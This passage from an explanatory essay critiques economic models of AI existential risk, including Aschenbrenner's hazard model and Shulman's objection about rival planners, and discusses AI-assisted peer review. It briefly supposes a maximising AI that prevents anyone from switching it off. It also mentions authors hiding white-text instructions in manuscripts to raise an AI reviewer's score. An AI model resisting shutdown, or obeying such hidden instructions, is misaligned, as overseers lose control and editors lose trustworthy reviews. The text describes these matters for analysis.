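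Officials often want to know what experts agree on. In a survey on safety practices, Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2023) found broad expert support for nearly all the practices they asked about. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both evaluators of the survey thought it valuable for policy, and that one had a minor conflict of interest.

According to *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, both evaluators also worried about how respondents and statements were selected. The people who answered may have been unusually concerned about safety, and some of the statements came from practices that the companies already accepted. Agreement with a statement is also weak evidence of how someone would handle trade-offs. A manager can agree that a company should test its models thoroughly and also that it should keep up with its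 rivals, and the survey can't show which the manager would put first if testing took three extra months.

One evaluator doubted that the survey supported its conclusion that AGI companies need to improve their risk management. Respondents might support a practice because companies already follow it, so strong support doesn't show that companies' risk management falls short. To show that, a researcher would have to compare the practices with what the companies do.

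### Taking one model apart

The most thorough public criticism concerns an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. Two readers worked through it with help from Trammell and sorted its conclusions by how much they depended on contentious assumptions. In that draft, the yearly hazard is proportional to

$$\frac{C^{\varepsilon}}{M^{\beta}},$$

where $C$ is the total output of consumer goods and $M$ is the total output of safety measures. The exponents $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ determine how strongly each affects the danger.

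Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1.2 and $\beta$ is 0.9. If both outputs grow tenfold, the hazard is multiplied by $10^{0.3}$, so it doubles. If people switch to safer products and $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.8, the same growth lowers the hazard by a fifth. The draft holds both exponents constant forever, and if $\varepsilon$ is far above $\beta$, catastrophe is certain. The readers thought either exponent could change with technology. For example, an advanced AI might make safety measures much more effective, so past measurements might be of little use for predicting the future.

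They therefore advised people to change their minds only slightly about any conclusion that depends on comparing the exponents. They were also unsure about the draft's claim that faster growth lowers the total risk. Four weaker conclusions seemed robust to them:

- As people get richer, it makes sense for society to spend more on protecting its future.
- A period of high risk followed by safety can emerge from a simple model, without a long list of special claims about future technologies.
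- Letting safety's share of spending change over time, instead of keeping it fixed, can sometimes make a large difference to the risk.
- If growth is inevitable and either always raises risk or always lowers it, but nobody knows which, society might as well speed it up.

The last conclusion rests on a very strong assumption, that growth either always raises the risk or always lowers it. If growth always raises the risk, humanity is doomed whatever it does, so only the case where growth lowers the risk should affect the decision. But growth might raise the risk for the next 30 years and lower it afterwards, in which case the argument fails. The readers said it was unclear whether the direction of the effect would stay the same.

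### The missing rivals

Carl Shulman, co-author of the cost-benefit study of catastrophic risk discussed earlier, made a deeper objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the draft. In the model, a single planner chooses for everyone. Such a planner would never have built nuclear weapons, because their only use would be against people whose welfare the planner counts. Shulman thinks that most of the danger comes from conflict and from harms that fall on others, and that the model therefore leaves out nearly all of the problem.

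In reply, a defender of the model argued that impatience matters more than rivalry. The US government might pay about ten times as much to reduce the risk if it valued foreigners as much as Americans, but it would pay vastly more than that if it valued future Americans as much as living ones. The planner in the model can be impatient, so on this view the model still captures a large part of the problem.

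Shulman answered that patience also raises the value of winning a conflict. In the earlier example of two states with a 10 percent risk of disaster, racing alone was worth 90 and a joint pause 60. If each state cares a thousand times as much about the outcome because it counts future generations, the values become 90,000 and 60,000, so it still races. The reply is convincing for a race between governments, but weaker for a company that accepts too much risk only because most of the harm would come after its managers retire.

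The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agreed with Shulman. He was glad that someone had worked out the details of a simple model, but thought that other readers were treating it as much stronger evidence than it was. Another reader similarly argued that, in economic models generally, solving the equations is often easy but choosing a few numbers to represent the world is hard, and different choices can reverse the result. As an easy exercise, the reader suggested changing the model in any way that makes its conclusion fail. This seldom produces a strong argument against the model, but it can give a better sense of how easily such results change.

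### How the model changed

According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for a "time of perils", but objected that it treats consumption as the source of risk, when the most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology. If so, richer people might limit their consumption without becoming much safer.

In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that Shulman joined, a reader tested the draft with extreme cases. If growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard in the model would not change, although the reader expected it to drop because nobody would be inventing new dangers. If all future growth happened in an instant, the model implied that extinction would almost never happen, whereas the reader thought such a jump would be very dangerous.

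The current version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper addresses some of these criticisms. Technology now contributes directly to the hazard, and an extended version of the model makes rapid progress itself dangerous, so an instant jump is no longer safe. They disagree with the reader about stagnation, because existing weapons would remain. They also criticise other economists for using models in which stagnation carries no risk. Jones's first model has this feature, because all risk ends when the planner switches off the AI.

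Shulman's objection also applies to the revision because it still has a single planner. The racing models of Fudenberg and Koh or of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more useful for studying what rivals would do.

### Critics who reject the value of growth

Most of these reviewers accept that economic growth is a benefit to weigh against the danger. Ecological economists, who study the economy as part of the natural world, often don't. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues argued in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (February 2026) that an economy that pursues endless growth will produce misaligned AI, because competition, profit and speed conflict with safety. They belong to the "post-growth" school, which wants rich countries to give up GDP growth as a goal.

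Their disagreement with Jones can be expressed as one about the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. They hold that extra income does little for people's well-being once their needs are met, which implies a very high curvature. In Jones's first model, a curvature of 3 already cut the period of AI use from 40 years to 2.4. If extra income had no value at all, growth could not justify any risk of extinction, although longer lives still might. Many economists dispute the claim about well-being. Its implications also differ for the billions of people whose basic needs are unmet, because they have more to gain from growth.

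O'Neill and colleagues propose several remedies, including replacing optimising with "satisficing", which means stopping when a result is good enough. An AI told to make at least 100 paperclips has less reason to take over the world than one told to make as many as possible. But the goal has to be worded correctly, because an AI that maximises its chance of having 100 paperclips still has a reason to guard them and to prevent anyone from switching it off.

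They also recommend caps on resources because of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more. If a new chip halves the energy needed for each answer but people ask for three times as many answers, total energy use rises by half. A cap prevents that rise, but it could also slow AI development, as could the limits on compute that other researchers propose for safety reasons. Other suggestions are to govern AI as a shared resource and to favour tools that people control over agents that act by themselves.

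The weakest step in their argument is the claim that building AGI in a growth-oriented economy would train it to pursue exponential growth. A company may want higher profits, but training rewards a model for particular answers and actions, and the model's goals need not resemble the company's. Ending growth policy also wouldn't remove the military motive, since a country that didn't care about GDP could still race if it feared that a rival would use superintelligence against it. The claim that competition makes companies careless is stronger, and it follows from the racing models without any assumption about growth as a social goal.

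Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the values behind research on existential risk. They say the field mostly defines existential risk as the loss of enormous future value, using utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. This objection applies most directly to arguments that give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. It is weaker against Shulman and Thornley, and against Jones's baseline for safety spending, because both count only people alive today. But both papers still reduce many people's attitudes to risk to a single standard, and neither discusses who should have the authority to choose it.

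O'Neill and colleagues also explain why economists and AI researchers often misunderstand each other when they discuss how much is at stake. Forecasts of AI's effect on GDP range from a few percent over ten years to explosive growth. Most AI researchers who make the high forecasts assume that AGI will arrive, while most economists who make the low ones consider only systems like those of recent years. Someone who expects the low forecast will find Jones's assumption of 10 percent growth strange, even before considering the question of extinction.

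### Who uses the results?

Academic citations are the easiest form of influence to trace. The RePEc entry for Jones's chapter on safety spending lists three research papers that cite it. Their topics are how socially minded firms should price and release AI, investors' beliefs about open and closed models, and gaps in coordination between companies' safety policies. RePEc mainly covers economics, so it would miss a citation in a law or a company's safety rules.

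Researchers can reach officials more directly by writing for them, as Weil and Arnold did when they commented on the draft report of California's AI advisers. Shulman and Thornley made their case easier for a government to use by following the government's own method of cost-benefit analysis. Jones's recommendation to spend 15.8 percent of GDP is harder to use because it doesn't specify a programme to fund and depends on a guess about how effective the spending would be.

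People can also repeat a memorable conclusion without its conditions. The newsletter 2PM, for example, treated Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about the safest speed as an argument against slowing down.

### Can review keep up?

Such papers take time to review carefully, and AI is making them easier to write. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, cite an estimate that peer review costs $1.5 billion a year in the United States alone, and report that editors in some fields link a surge of submissions to AI-assisted writing. Theory is especially prone to such a surge because an author with an AI assistant can change one assumption and derive a new set of results in an afternoon, while a referee still has to decide whether the assumption makes sense.

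AI could also help with reviewing. Klotzbücher and colleagues gave GPT-5 Pro the same instructions as The Unjournal's human evaluators and compared its scores for 45 papers with the evaluators' scores. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two reviewers put the papers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.43 between two human evaluators and, after a correction for averaging, 0.44 between GPT-5 Pro and a single human.

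GPT-5 Pro agreed with the human evaluators about as well as they agreed with each other, which was not very well. Two evaluators of the same paper differed by 11 points on average, and the gap for *Existential Risk and Growth* was 27. The model's average score was 81, compared with 74 for the evaluators, and it avoided very high and very low scores. It found nearly all the problems the experts raised in some papers but missed important ones in others. The study used a single prompt to a model that is no longer the newest, so a more advanced system would probably do better. Most of the papers were empirical, so the results provide little evidence about how well an AI reviewer would judge a theoretical model.

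AI reviewers bring new problems. An author can hide instructions in a manuscript, for instance in white text on a white page, to get a higher score. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) also describes an experiment in which language models favoured economics papers from elite institutions. An AI referee might therefore give famous economists the same advantage that Growiec suspects human editors give them.

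The known errors in this literature suggest that reviewers could sensibly leave mechanical checks to AI and judge the models' assumptions themselves. Trammell found a faulty proof, a coding error gave Houlden the wrong length for some pauses, and Jones's spending model counts ten years of safety but only one year of its cost. An AI that reran the code and checked the units might have caught all three. Shulman's objection to the assumption of a single planner would stand even if every equation in the model were correct.

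The evidence can also change before reviewers finish checking a piece of work. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord published estimates of how inefficient reinforcement learning is, based on company charts that lacked full labels. Six months later, The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) noted that nobody had independently checked the whole calculation, and asked whether a check was still worth doing, since newer research had changed the evidence.

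### A checklist for reading these papers

1. Find the guess that matters most, halve it and double it, and see whether the recommendation changes. It may be the effect of safety spending and not the probability of doom.
2. Work out what the chosen numbers imply about ordinary life, such as how many years of income a year of life is worth.
3. Check what happens when development stops. A model in which stopping is perfectly safe will make stopping look better than it is.
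4. If one planner makes all the decisions, ask what rival companies or states would do instead.
5. Try another plausible formula for the hazard, especially one in which the effect of technology or safety work changes over time.
6. Ask whose welfare counts, and how much extra income is worth to them.
7. Look for a public review, a correction or a working copy of the code, and compare the newest version with the one that people quote.
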